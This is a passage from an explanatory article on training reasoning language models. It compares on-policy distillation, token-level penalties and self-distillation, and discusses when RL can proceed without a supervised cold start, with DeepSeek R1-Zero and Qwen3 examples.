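In a stronger test, they removed the teacher and gave a fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. This matched on-policy distillation on the 2024 competition problems. Making the penalty larger where the student was less certain raised the score to 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for on-policy distillation. Some of the benefit of on-policy distillation may therefore come from steering the student away from its own low-probability tokens.

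Teachers may still be necessary. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, had already been trained extensively, and Ding and Zhang ran it with its thinking mode off. During training with the fixed penalty, its responses grew to about 12,000 tokens, so it may have been recovering an ability to reason at length. Avoiding unlikely tokens could not teach the chemistry student a reaction it had never learned.

A model that acts as its own teacher can also lose ability. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) showed the solution to each maths problem to the copy of the model acting as teacher. Across five models that reason at length, accuracy on competition problems fell by up to a relative 17%. As with answer-visible labels, the student had to imitate predictions that relied on information it didn't have.

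### When can a developer skip the cold start?

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known model trained by RL without a cold start. Its base model had a 15.6% success rate on the 2024 competition problems, which gave RL plenty of successes to learn from. At that rate, eight attempts per problem would produce at least one success on up to 74% of problems, compared with 9% for the untrained chemistry student.

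Without a cold start, R1-Zero produced reasoning traces that were hard to read. It was scored mainly on the answer and its format, so the reward did little to encourage clear writing. A developer who wants readable reasoning may still need labels, even if the model can reach the answers without them.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes SFT as essential when a model doesn't know the task or can't produce enough correct attempts. Model size alone doesn't determine whether SFT is needed. Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base initially gained substantially from SFT on maths labels but ended no better after RL. Repeated passes over the labels made its final score worse.

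Sampling the untrained student before making any labels can also show whether to skip SFT. If the student gives both right and wrong answers in eight attempts at many of the RL problems, a short trial of RL alone is worth running.
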